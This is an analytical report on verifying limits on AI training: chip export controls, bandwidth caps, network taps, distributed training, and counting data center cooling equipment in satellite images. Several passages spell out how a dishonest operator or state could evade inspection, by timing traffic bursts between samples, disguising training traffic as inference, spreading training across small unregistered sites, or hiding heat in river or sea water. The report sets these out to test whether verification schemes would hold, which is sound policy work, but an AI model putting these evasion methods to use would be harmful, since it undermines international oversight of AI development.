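The original US export controls on AI chips, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), relied partly on the speed of a chip's links. They covered chips that could transfer at least 600 gigabytes per second over all their inputs and outputs, excluding connections to memory, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). A chip also had to exceed a limit on processing performance to be covered, so a manufacturer could escape the control by reducing either the chip's transfer speed or its performance.

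Within about a month of the rule, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 with the NVLink connections slowed from 600 gigabytes per second to 400. In 2023 it slowed the H100's links from 900 gigabytes per second to 400 and sold that version as the H800. The A800 and H800 kept the full speed of the original chips for the arithmetic used in AI.

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, on which it based R1, with 2,048 H800s in less than two months. DeepSeek's technical report describes how its engineers coped with the slower links. They avoided a common way of dividing the model that requires constant exchanges within a server, and sent each token's data to at most four servers. They set aside 20 of each GPU's 132 processing units to manage communication. These workarounds took skill and some computing power, but the slower links didn't prevent DeepSeek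 from training a leading model.

Nvidia's change also left the connections between servers unchanged. DeepSeek's servers communicated over a separate network that gave each GPU 50 gigabytes per second in each direction, the same as in a typical H100 cluster.

In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) that it was dropping the bandwidth test, citing public comments, recent technology and its own analysis of the first rule's effect. It kept the performance limit and added one on "performance density", which is processing performance relative to chip area. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that these changes were a response to workarounds that used a larger number of smaller chips. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) adds that the agency wanted to simplify exporters'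 calculations. The A800 and H800 then needed licenses too, but Chinese companies had been able to buy them legally for about a year.

The threshold failed partly because Nvidia could cheaply lower one specification and keep the rest of the chip. It was also far too high to stop training. In the DeepSeek-R1 example, exchanging gradients between racks takes less than 2 gigabytes per second per GPU, and the H800 offered 400. BIS could not have fixed this by setting a much lower threshold for each chip, because chips that slow could not share a large model even for inference. A bandwidth limit would be useful between groups of chips in a data center, but an export rule for individual chips doesn't cover those connections.

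### Caps around groups of chips

In 2024 Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the research organization RAND proposed a limit called a "fixed set", which would let a chip communicate quickly only with an authorized group of other chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest groups of 128 chips, with outside connections fast enough for tokens but too slow for gradients. They think existing technology could do this with minor modifications. Inspectors would need physical access to the data center but would not need access to the operator's code.

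Manufacturers could build a limit on traffic between chips into the chips themselves. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, points out that current chips lack this feature and that manufacturers can't add it later unless the chips already have suitable firmware. Chips now in use would remain outside the system for the rest of their working lives. Network equipment outside the chips could enforce the limit instead, which also works for older chips.

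Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested a simple version of the second approach on two servers, each with two Nvidia A100s. They installed software that reported the traffic between the servers, then compared several kinds of work:

| Work | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Training two small language models | 2 to 3 gigabytes per second |
| Answering text questions | About 10 kilobytes per second |
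| Generating images | Peaks of about 700 kilobytes per second |
| Training with an exchange only every 500 steps | Bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes per second |

A limit of 1 megabyte per second separated training from inference in every test. The main exception was loading a model onto the servers before inference, which briefly exceeded the limit. An operator could load models through a server that inspectors trust, or an agreement could allow occasional bursts in one direction.

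Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that an engineering team could deploy similar software in a couple of person-weeks. But the software ran on the operator's own machines, so a dishonest operator could easily make it report false numbers. It also sampled traffic only every 15 seconds, so an operator could schedule bursts between samples. To catch this, the researchers added an alert for traffic above 2 gigabytes in an hour. Another developer, Amodo, has put a limiter on network cards that have their own processors, which could make tampering harder.

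Four old GPUs are also a poor model of a commercial data center. A rack of 72 GPUs running at the inference speed assumed above would need 1.4 megabytes per second, so the limit used in the test would stop legitimate work. Inspectors would have to adjust the limit to the number of GPUs and the kind of work, and operators would have reason to exaggerate their needs.

### Checking how a cluster is wired

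A cap on traffic between chips doesn't work if the operator can bypass it with a second cable, so inspectors need to verify which chips are in the cluster and how they connect.

The simplest method is visual inspection. Scher and Thiergart note that inspectors could immediately start visiting data centers, counting chips and installing cameras, if governments let them in. They could compare the cables with a declared wiring plan and check the serial numbers stored in the transceivers. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft on agreements between rival states, also calls for continuous monitoring of who enters the building and what equipment they touch. It proposes sensors to detect suspicious radio signals and sounds, which could carry data without a cable.

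Chips could eventually prove their configuration by using secure boot, which allows only approved software to start, and then reporting their connections in signed messages. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers such features the most revealing of the technical options, but warns that they pose severe security problems. A government may not trust a chip from a rival country to report honestly, and operators might have to replace chips that are not secure enough.

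### Recording traffic on the links

Inspectors would need to record the content of the traffic to learn which model is running or what it is doing, because caps and wiring checks do not show this. Baker and colleagues call the recording devices network taps and treat them as one of six largely independent ways to verify an agreement.

A tap can begin with a passive splitter, a piece of glass that sends part of the light in an optical fiber down a second fiber. It has no electronics to hack. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), by a group that includes researchers from the Oxford Hardware AI Governance Lab, describes a design that uses splitters and needs no processor that both the operator and the inspector trust.

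*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a proposed scheme in which a tap turns each stretch of traffic into a hash, a short code that changes if any of the data changes, and sends only the signed hashes to the inspector. The operator keeps the traffic and a list of what each stretch contains, such as the answer to a particular request. Later the inspector picks some stretches at random, and the operator enters the data for those stretches into an isolated computer system inside the facility. This system checks the data against the hashes, reruns the declared work and compares the results. The inspector learns only what the two sides agreed to disclose, for example that the answer came from an approved model.

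Random checks can be sparse. If a fraction *f* of the records is false and the inspector checks *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

*chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ*

If 1 percent of records are false, checking 300 at random gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. Inspections can deter cheating without certain detection if the chance of detection multiplied by what the operator would lose if caught exceeds what it hopes to gain.

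This is much easier for inference than for training, because inference produces far less data. At 1.4 megabytes per second, a rack of 72 GPUs running inference produces about 120 gigabytes a day, which fits on an ordinary disk. Training DeepSeek-R1 would produce nearly 12 million gigabytes a day from each rack. The operator would probably have to save the model at intervals and, when an inspector asked for the traffic, reproduce it exactly, which is difficult because GPUs can give slightly different results when they repeat the same work.

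Such differences also create a political problem. A hash may fail to match because of cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. The checks deter nobody if an operator can always blame a fault, but the agreement will soon collapse if the inspector treats every mismatch as a violation. Beforehand, the two sides would need to test the system thoroughly and agree on how to investigate a mismatch.

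Taps also miss work that never crosses a monitored link, such as training a small model within one group of chips. Inspectors would have to show that the declared work accounts for all the chips' time, perhaps using power measurements.

The table compares the proposals as of late 2026.

| Proposal | Who installs it | What inspectors learn | Cost in secrecy | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set built into chips | Chip manufacturer | That fast links stay within the group | Low | Needs new chips or suitable firmware |
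| Cap on network equipment | Operator, under inspection | Amount and timing of traffic | Low, though patterns may give hints about the models | Small prototypes that are not secure |
| Wiring checks | Inspectors | Number and layout of chips | Moderate, since the layout is a trade secret | Possible now by hand; electronic proof needs research |
| Traffic recorders | Operator and inspectors, each checking the other | Agreed facts about sampled work | Potentially high if the isolated system leaks | Early prototypes and a draft design |

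The draft design's target is for recorders to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware they monitor, and ideally less than 1 percent. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* estimates that a small engineering team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

Making recorders reliable would take much longer. Nobody has yet shown how to prove from a cluster's internal traffic that it ran only the declared work. Baker and colleagues expect that operators could get around the technical methods until research has advanced substantially. Both sides would also have to trust the computers that rerun the work with secret models and customer data, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

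### Training with little communication

The main objection to bandwidth limits is that training may not always need so much traffic. Local training methods let each group of chips take many steps on its own before the groups average their results. The best-known is DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, which Google researchers introduced in 2023. Waiting 100 steps between exchanges cuts the traffic to a hundredth. Developers can also compress each exchange by sending only the most important changes and saving the rest for the next.

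Covenant-72B, a model with 72.7 billion weights, is the largest published run of this kind that Rahman found as of May 2026. Clark (2026) reports in *ImportAI 449* that about 20 participants, each with eight Nvidia B200s, trained it over the internet on 1.1 trillion tokens. They compressed the data they exchanged 146-fold with negligible loss of quality, and the chips spent 94.5 percent of the time computing. The model matched Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023.

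Covenant-72B used about 4.8 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, a seventh of the computing that DeepSeek used for V3 and less than 1 percent of what Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5. It was still a large step for models trained over the internet. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* found that earlier ones, including the 40-billion-weight Consilience, had used about a thousandth of the computing of leading models.

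**Can a cap still stop it?** Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested DiLoCo with an exchange every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the bursts still far exceeded the limit. They did not combine it with compression like Covenant's, and the combination looks more dangerous. Suppose the racks training a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 exchanged results every 1,000 steps and compressed them as much as Covenant did:

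*1.34 terabytes ÷ (10 seconds × 1,000 × 146) = 0.92 megabytes per second*

If an operator spread the exchange evenly over the 1,000 steps, each rack would stay below the limit of 1 megabyte per second and send less than a rack doing ordinary inference, so inspectors could not tell the two apart by volume. The alert at 2 gigabytes an hour would detect the exchange, but a busy inference rack would also trigger it.

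Nobody has trained a model this way at that size, and the quality would suffer. A formula that Rahman fitted to smaller experiments implies that exchanging only every 1,000 steps would waste about 15 percent of the computing for a model with 250 billion weights. Averaging many copies that have drifted apart would add to the loss. Even so, the 90,000-to-1 gap between training and inference could narrow as methods improve, and an agreement would need to revise its caps accordingly.

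*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests that bandwidth limits and similar measures might work for about a year before developers adapt. That could give governments time to build better security into chips. But it finds no fundamental reason for the limits to hold if developers have AI that can quickly invent new algorithms.

**Work that resembles inference.** Most of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into generating the answers that the model learns from, and separate sites can do this with little communication. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* notes that this work, like generating artificial training data, is easier to divide than the initial training on large amounts of text. A data center with capped traffic could therefore generate answers for a model being trained elsewhere. Other methods update only a small fraction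 of the weights, so they have fewer gradients to send. Sarbakysh and Moskvin left these cases for later research.

### Covert training at many small sites

Low-communication methods also make it easier to train on chips that inspectors don't know about. An evader could spread the chips over many buildings, each too small to stand out in satellite images, and connect them through the ordinary internet.

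The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organization that wants an international halt to the development of superhuman AI, examined this possibility in April 2026. In 2025 its staff had drafted an agreement under which states would monitor every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Chips counted as one cluster if they were in the same place, had links between machines faster than 25 gigabits per second, or were networked to work together. The last condition already covered distributed training, but MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that it would be hard to enforce because the owner of a small site found by inspectors could deny that it belonged to anything larger.

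For the analysis, Rahman built a simulator to estimate what an evader could achieve. It assumes sites at or below the limit of 16 H100-equivalents, internet connections of 100 megabits per second and up to two years of training. The table gives the cheapest design for each amount of computing. Distributed training tends to produce models that are too small for the computing used, so the last column shows how much computing an efficient, centralized run would need for a model of the same quality.

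| Operations used in training | Sites | Hardware cost | Operations an efficient run would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (limit in MIRI's draft agreement) | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ (threshold in the EU's AI Act) | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ (Meta's Llama 3.1 405B) | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶ (threshold in California's SB 53) | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

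Rahman concludes that distributed training can produce models as capable as the current frontier, but the simulator's figures only weakly support this. Even the $3.8 billion network would produce a model equivalent to an efficient run of 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, less than a third of the estimate for GPT-5. The results for the larger networks are also extrapolated far beyond the experiments, which used at most 16 copies of a model and 16 billion weights. The finding that an evader could pass the lower thresholds is much better supported, since the 10²⁴ design needs only two sites and about twice the computing used to train Covenant-72B.

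**Slowing or watching the internet.** Bandwidth has a strong effect on the cost. These are the simulator's results for 10²⁵ operations:

| Connection at each site | Sites | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 16 | $13 million |
| 100 megabits per second | 34 | $31 million |
| 30 megabits per second | 168 | $119 million |
| 10 megabits per second | 3,082 | $2.8 billion |

The last row suggests that strict caps could work better than the DeepSeek-R1 calculation implies. That calculation assumed large racks and ignored most losses, while the simulator assumes small sites. Without experiments at either scale, the safe level for a cap remains uncertain.

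Such a cap would apply only to declared data centers. The average American household downloads at 310 megabits per second, and no government is likely to slow everyone's internet to 10 megabits per second to stop a few evaders.

Monitoring internet traffic is not much more promising. Rahman calculates that a training run above 10²⁵ operations could use less than 40 megabits per second at each site. The data would be encrypted, and an evader could vary its timing or route it through intermediaries. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives the example of INTELLECT-1, whose developers exchanged data over the internet only once every 38 minutes. They could have delayed some exchanges further to hide the pattern. Investigators might still find clues in the amounts of data and the addresses, but cloud companies would have to share their records.

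**A limit on memory.** MIRI's main remedy is to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Under the original definition, an evader could put 50 older A100s at one site. These have slightly less computing power than 16 H100s but 4,000 gigabytes of memory, enough for a much larger model. MIRI says the memory limit would require five times as many sites and nearly double an evader's costs. Rahman's later paper puts the cost increase at roughly 50 percent for a run of 10²⁵ operations.

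In Rahman's own results, the cheapest designs for 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations already use sites with 16 H100s, which have exactly the permitted amount of memory, so the new rule would not affect them. MIRI says the change closes the loophole, but it would only make some ways of using the loophole more expensive. The rule would, however, have covered the participants in Covenant-72B, each of which used eight B200s, with about 1,500 gigabytes of memory and slightly more computing power than 16 H100s.

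Chip records and whistleblowers are more likely than network monitoring to reveal training spread across several sites. Rahman rates a chip registry with location checks, and rewards for whistleblowers, as highly effective against companies and other private groups, but less so against states. A large network needs many technicians, any of whom might report it. Inspectors who found one site might find evidence of others. But newer training methods can continue after losing some sites, so inspectors would do best to inspect all suspected sites at once.

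These methods work well against the largest networks. Training with 10²⁶ operations would take about 75,000 H100s, equivalent to a ninth of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates was smuggled into China through 2025, and staff would have to maintain thousands of sites. The 10²⁴ run, however, needs only 32 H100s at two sites. Each site would draw about as much power as 20 households, and a handful of people could run both. Inspectors would need a nearly complete chip registry to notice that so few were missing.

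Governments could respond by lowering the size at which clusters must register. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that this would make tracking more difficult and intrusive. Halving MIRI's memory limit would lower it to 640 gigabytes, the amount in one standard server with eight H100s. Many universities and ordinary companies own more than one such server.

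## Counting cooling equipment from satellite images

When training is spread over the internet, its traffic can be hidden among other traffic, but the chips still give off heat. Epoch AI estimates a site's computing power by counting the outdoor cooling fans in satellite images. Its census of AI data centers is the best public evidence of what this method can do.

### What a satellite can see

In a modern AI data center, a liquid flows through metal plates attached to the chips, absorbs their heat and passes it to water, which carries it out of the room. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a chiller, which works like a refrigerator, then usually moves the heat either to a cooling tower or straight to the outside air.

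| Equipment | How it removes heat | Appearance from above |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling tower | Evaporates some of the water to cool the rest | Clusters of large fans, some of them several meters wide |
| Air-cooled chiller | Refrigerates the water and blows air over its own hot coils | Long boxes with many small fans |
| Air-cooled condenser or dry cooler | Blows air over hot pipes without evaporating water | Wide arrays of fans that resemble cooling towers |
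| Water-cooled chiller | Refrigerates the water and sends the heat to a cooling tower | Usually indoors and out of sight |

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its researchers start their search for data centers with company announcements, news reports, databases and social media. They seldom find a site by scanning the map. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they looked at satellite images of the county, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognized buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in Ohio, they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby.

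The researchers distinguish a data center from a warehouse or a factory by looking for a combination of cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite are sharp enough to show land clearing and new roofs, but counting the fans on a chiller requires commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 centimeters or less. The researchers also search for building and air quality permits, which may give the number of generators or the design of the cooling system.

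### From chillers to chips at Colossus 2

Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data center in Memphis, is a good test because the company later published figures for its first cluster. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* records 121 air-cooled chillers in an image from September 8, 2025.

Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each unit from its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. It worked out the relationship from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The next step gives the power available to the computing equipment, or IT power:

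*IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead*

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies, lighting and other equipment. Epoch AI concluded that the 121 chillers could support 200 megawatts, or about 1.65 megawatts each. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter* had counted 119 chillers two weeks earlier and also estimated about 200 megawatts.

Epoch AI then converts power into chips:

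*number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)*

The server overhead covers the other parts of an AI server, such as its ordinary processors and networking. The IT overhead covers computing equipment outside those servers. For Nvidia's GB200 racks, the two multiply to 1.74. Each GPU in such a rack draws up to 1.2 kilowatts, so if all 200 megawatts is IT power,

*200,000 kilowatts ÷ (1.2 × 1.74) = about 96,000 GPUs*

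Each of these GPUs has about 2.5 times the computing capacity of an H100, so together they count as roughly 242,000 H100-equivalents.

SpaceX stated in the filing for its stock market listing that the first cluster had about 110,000 GB200 processors and 210 megawatts of "compute power". Epoch AI interprets the 210 megawatts as the power of the GPU servers alone. Adding the other computing equipment gives 239 megawatts of IT power, and the processors are equivalent to 278,000 H100s. The estimates from the chiller count were therefore 16 percent too low for power and 13 percent too low for computing capacity. SpaceXAI may have added chillers between the September image and October, when Epoch AI believes the cluster started up.

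A few months later, the same method exposed an exaggeration by Elon Musk, who announced in January 2026 that Colossus 2 had reached 1 gigawatt. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that the site had only 350 megawatts of cooling, based on a satellite image that Epoch AI published. Even if the true capacity had been twice that estimate, the site would have been 300 megawatts short of the claim. By June, Epoch AI calculated that the site had enough cooling for about 850 megawatts of computing equipment and enough power equipment for about 900.

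### How large the errors are

Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be twice or half what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. In practice, Epoch AI's estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of the reference values it could obtain. It expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time. For the first image of Colossus 2, that range is 143 to 280 megawatts, or 68,000 to 134,000 GPUs.

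The record of 77 to 118 percent probably overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI adjusted the model using the same reference data after finding larger errors. Some of the reference values are also estimates, such as IT power calculated from a reported number of chips. Epoch AI obtained a confirmed cooling capacity in only two cases, and the model was almost exactly right in both.

A Google building in Omaha shows how close the model can come. It has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the model gives them a capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit says that the towers can handle 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By the industry's usual conversion, 3 gallons per minute can remove 4,396 watts of heat:

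*144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts = 211.7 megawatts*

This confirms the size of the cooling towers but provides little information about the computers they cool. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the IT power of each building at only 79 megawatts. Unless the two figures are for different buildings, Google has installed far more cooling than its computers need.

Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. When Epoch AI first analyzed Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, it mistook the air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was implausible for a building of that size.

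Converting power to computing capacity also requires knowing which chips a data center uses. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of IT power but only 81,000 H100-equivalents, because it uses less efficient Ascend chips. That is 21 megawatts per 10,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 8.6 for the first cluster at Colossus 2. An analyst who thought Horinger used the same Nvidia chips as that cluster would overestimate its computing power by a factor of 2.4. Empty racks can also lead to overestimates, since operators often install the cooling before filling the racks. Epoch AI assumes that about 76 percent of Horinger's racks are in use, based on a report about the surrounding area.

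Other evidence can narrow the range. For each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of total power, from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147. It put IT power at 103 megawatts per building. In September 2026 Oracle, which owns the chips, said it had delivered six buildings with 618 megawatts, exactly six times 103, as Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* notes. But Epoch AI already had the 103-megawatt figure from the site's developer, so the match confirms the developer's figure more than the cooling model.

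These errors matter more for checking what a site's owner declares than for finding a large site. At a site with 950 megawatts of IT power, even a 10 percent error is 95 megawatts, enough for more than 90,000 H100-equivalents by the usual rule of thumb, so counting fans would not reveal a few thousand secretly added chips.

### How much of the world the census covers

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) launched the census in November 2025 with 13 sites, all in the United States. These sites had about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that chip companies had delivered by then, which Epoch AI gave as about 15 percent. By late November 2026, Epoch AI covered 96 sites with 15.1 gigawatts of IT power in total. It estimated its coverage at 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, with a 90 percent range from 30 to 79 percent.

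Koopmanschap and Barten used the older figure of 15 percent in July 2026, which made detection look harder than it was. Coverage tripled in about a year mainly because Epoch AI examined more sites and began looking outside the United States. Much of the remainder is probably easy to see. The census leaves out most data centers that opened before 2024 and prioritizes the largest. Epoch AI warns that many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold significant computing power.

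However, the census does not test how well satellites could find a data center its owner wanted to hide. Most entries in the census began with an announcement, a news story or a permit, and a government breaking a treaty would try to prevent all three.

### Telling whether a site is running

The Federation of American Scientists, a US research organization with long experience of analyzing images of nuclear sites, examined two data centers in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. The first is a 100-megawatt project in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its builder, Khazna, reported on April 21, 2025 that the steel structures were complete. But an image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations, and the steel did not look nearly complete until August.

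The other case is Colossus 1, SpaceXAI's older data center in Memphis. Epoch AI's estimates of its capacity ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300. The Federation of American Scientists considers such estimates useful approximations of capacity, but not measurements of the energy a site uses. The Federation's study is not a fully independent check, because its author had worked on Epoch AI's census.

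The study is more cautious than Epoch AI about ordinary satellite images, finding them good for following construction but poorly suited to discovering unknown sites or tracking finished ones. Epoch AI's reliance on news and permits supports the doubt about discovering sites. The doubt about tracking finished ones seems too strong, at least where cooling towers are visible. A satellite records different colors at slightly different moments, so a tower's spinning fan leaves colored streaks in the image. Epoch AI used these streaks to conclude that one building at Horinger was running by June 2025. In March 2026 it saw water vapor above that building's towers but none above a second building, where a crane was still at work. Streaks appeared at the second building in May.

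**Thermal images** offer more direct evidence, because equipment is warmer when it is running. SatVu (2025), a British company that sells thermal images from space, published one of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, with pixels 3.5 meters across. SatVu says the image shows which rooftop chillers and transformers were active. The company called the view near real time, but *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* reports that the image probably dates from 2023, before SatVu's first satellite failed. SatVu launched a replacement, HotSat-2, in March 2026 and began selling its images in June, according to SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026).

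The study by the Federation of American Scientists did not use thermal images but recommends them for future research. The best example from an AI data center comes from drones. *Vulcan Weekly Research* shows warm heat exchangers along the first two buildings at Stargate Abilene in late 2025. Its publisher, SynMax, which sells such monitoring, calls this definitive evidence of AI work on Nvidia GPUs. That goes too far, because the bitcoin mine in Rockdale would also look warm. Warm heat exchangers also don't show that a building is fully operational. SynMax described both buildings that way, while Epoch AI dates full operation of the second to December 24, based partly on a regulatory filing. The second building may have been running with only some of its chips.

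A site that looks cold in a thermal image may also be only temporarily idle. Stargate Abilene went offline for days at a time in its first winter because of trouble with its power and cooling equipment, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. Inspectors who relied on such images would therefore need many, taken at different times and in different weather.

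### How small a data center can be and still stand out

Koopmanschap and Barten examined how the visible signs of a data center disappear as it gets smaller. They compared the cooling equipment for three sizes of facility with the equipment on ordinary commercial buildings in the United States.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Likely cooling equipment | How common it is on US commercial buildings |
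|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or a large water-cooled chiller plant | 43 percent of buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, but only 3 percent of smaller ones |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | 3 percent of buildings, with 19 percent of all floor space, have central chillers |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Small air conditioning units | 43 percent of buildings have packaged units of this kind |

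A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square meters, and a row of tall cooling towers beside such a small building is conspicuous. The chillers of a facility with 1,000 H100-equivalents look like those of a hospital, hotel or supermarket. A facility with 100 fits in a 12-meter shipping container and, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, has no noticeable external cooling. The commercial model they cite does have outdoor condensers, but these look like ordinary air conditioners.

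The percentages alone don't explain why detection should become so much harder below 10,000, because cooling towers on smaller buildings are about as rare as central chillers on buildings in general. The larger facility stands out because its cooling plant is large for the building. Rarity is also of limited help, because the United States has nearly 6 million commercial buildings, and even 3 percent of them is almost 180,000 places to check.

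The limit of 10,000 is based on a single open analysis, a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer that classifies satellite images. It recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample therefore doesn't show whether the program can recognize sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a more thorough search, or an intelligence agency, might find smaller facilities. A high success rate on known data centers also doesn't show how many warehouses and factories the program would wrongly flag in a search of a whole country.

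Real sites suggest that the limit is approximate in the other direction too. SpaceXAI's site in Atlanta has 11,000 H100-equivalents and 17 megawatts of IT power, just above the limit. Epoch AI's *xAI QTS Atlanta* bases its estimate on satellite images, company disclosures and regulatory filings, and does not list the cooling model among its methods. Although Amazon was not trying to hide anything, its standard data center can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium chips with no obvious fans outside. Epoch AI can't yet apply its cooling model to these buildings, though it expects the design to become less practical as chips draw more power in less space.

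### Hiding the heat

Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately concealed facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the largest would be difficult to hide. They describe their evidence on concealment as very uncertain.

Water offers a way to do without outdoor fans. Suppose a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents produces 100 megawatts of heat and warms river water by 10 degrees Celsius. Heating a kilogram of water by one degree takes 4.19 kilojoules, so the site needs

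*100,000 kilowatts ÷ (4.19 × 10) = about 2,400 kilograms of water per second*

That is 2.4 cubic meters per second, the flow of a small river, and a large river or the sea could easily supply it. A 10-megawatt site would need a tenth as much. The operator would replace a visible array of fans with intake and outlet pipes and a plume of warm water. In the United States, the Clean Water Act regulates such discharges, but a government hiding a data center could ignore its own environmental rules.

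Putting the computers under the sea would hide the building as well. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers a cluster of 150 to 200 megawatts that releases its heat into the surrounding water. Satellites have tracked warm water up to 100 kilometers from a South Korean nuclear plant, but that plant is about 30 times as large and releases its water at one point on the surface. Heat from many deep, scattered modules would mix with much more water before reaching the surface. According to the paper, HotSat-2 probably would not solve the problem, partly because its camera uses a different infrared band from the usual one for such measurements. Underwater microphones might detect the site, and ordinary or radar satellites could see the ships and equipment needed to build it.

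An operator can also put a data center at a site that already has a large cooling plant, such as a factory or a power station. Inspectors would then need to know how much heat the declared activity should produce. Satellite images are therefore most useful for deciding which sites deserve a closer look.

### Restricting the supply of cooling equipment

A government might also try to deny cooling equipment to a rival or to anyone who refuses inspections. Restricting chillers, cooling towers and pumps would affect far more buyers outside AI than inside it. Some parts of a liquid cooling system are more specialized. A coolant distribution unit pumps liquid through the racks and passes its heat to the building's water. Cold plates are metal plates on the chips, and quick connectors let technicians detach a server without spilling the coolant.

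| Part | Leading or well-known suppliers | Other uses |
|---|---|---|
| Chillers | Carrier, Trane, Johnson Controls, Daikin, Midea | Offices, hospitals, factories |
| Cooling towers | Baltimore Aircoil, Evapco, SPX | Power plants, factories, large buildings |
| Pumps | Grundfos, Xylem, Wilo, KSB | Water supply, heating, industry |
| Coolant distribution units | Vertiv, Schneider Electric, CoolIT, Delta Electronics, Envicool | Scientific supercomputers |
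| Cold plates | Asia Vital Components, Auras, Cooler Master, Boyd, JetCool | Supercomputers, power electronics |
| Quick connectors | CPC, Stäubli, Parker Hannifin, Danfoss | Medical devices, industrial machinery |

Market shares are much harder to establish than for high-bandwidth memory, because many of these suppliers are private or belong to larger groups that do not report sales of each product. The list still shows that supply is not concentrated in one or two countries. It includes companies from the United States, Europe, Japan and Taiwan, as well as Midea and Envicool from China. Envicool makes all three kinds of specialized part.

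The specialized parts would be somewhat harder to replace than a chiller. A leak can destroy a rack worth millions of dollars, so buyers want plates and connectors that the chip company has tested. But these parts are much easier to make than HBM. A cold plate is mainly a piece of copper with fine channels in it, and the Open Compute Project, an industry group, publishes a standard for quick connectors so that products from different companies fit together. A sudden ban would probably delay a project by months while the buyer found and tested another supplier, and by less in a country that already makes the parts.

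Reporting requirements look more promising than a ban. Sales reports for large coolant distribution units could help a regulator find new clusters, since few buyers outside computing need such units. If each unit handled 1.3 megawatts, a 10-megawatt site would need eight, plus some spares. The regulator would still miss sites that used air cooling or homemade equipment, and would need suppliers in several countries, including China, to cooperate.

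**Other ways to cool the chips.** Buyers who could not get a particular kind of cooling equipment would have several alternatives:

- **Different outdoor equipment.** Operators can switch from one type to another fairly quickly. At Colossus 1, SpaceXAI added large cooling towers in 2025 and removed some of its air-cooled chillers. By February 2026 it had disconnected or removed the rest and was using only towers, while Epoch AI's estimate of the site's IT power rose from 268 to 340 megawatts.
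- **Industrial chillers.** A factory or office building uses much the same machines, so a buyer could order them through a company in another industry or buy them secondhand.
- **River or sea water.** It can replace chillers and towers where the site is close enough, but the operator still needs pumps, heat exchangers and a way to carry heat away from the chips.
- **Air cooling.** Fans inside the servers can cool many AI chips, including versions of the H100, without cold plates or coolant distribution units. Air carries much less heat than liquid, so the operator has to spread the chips out.

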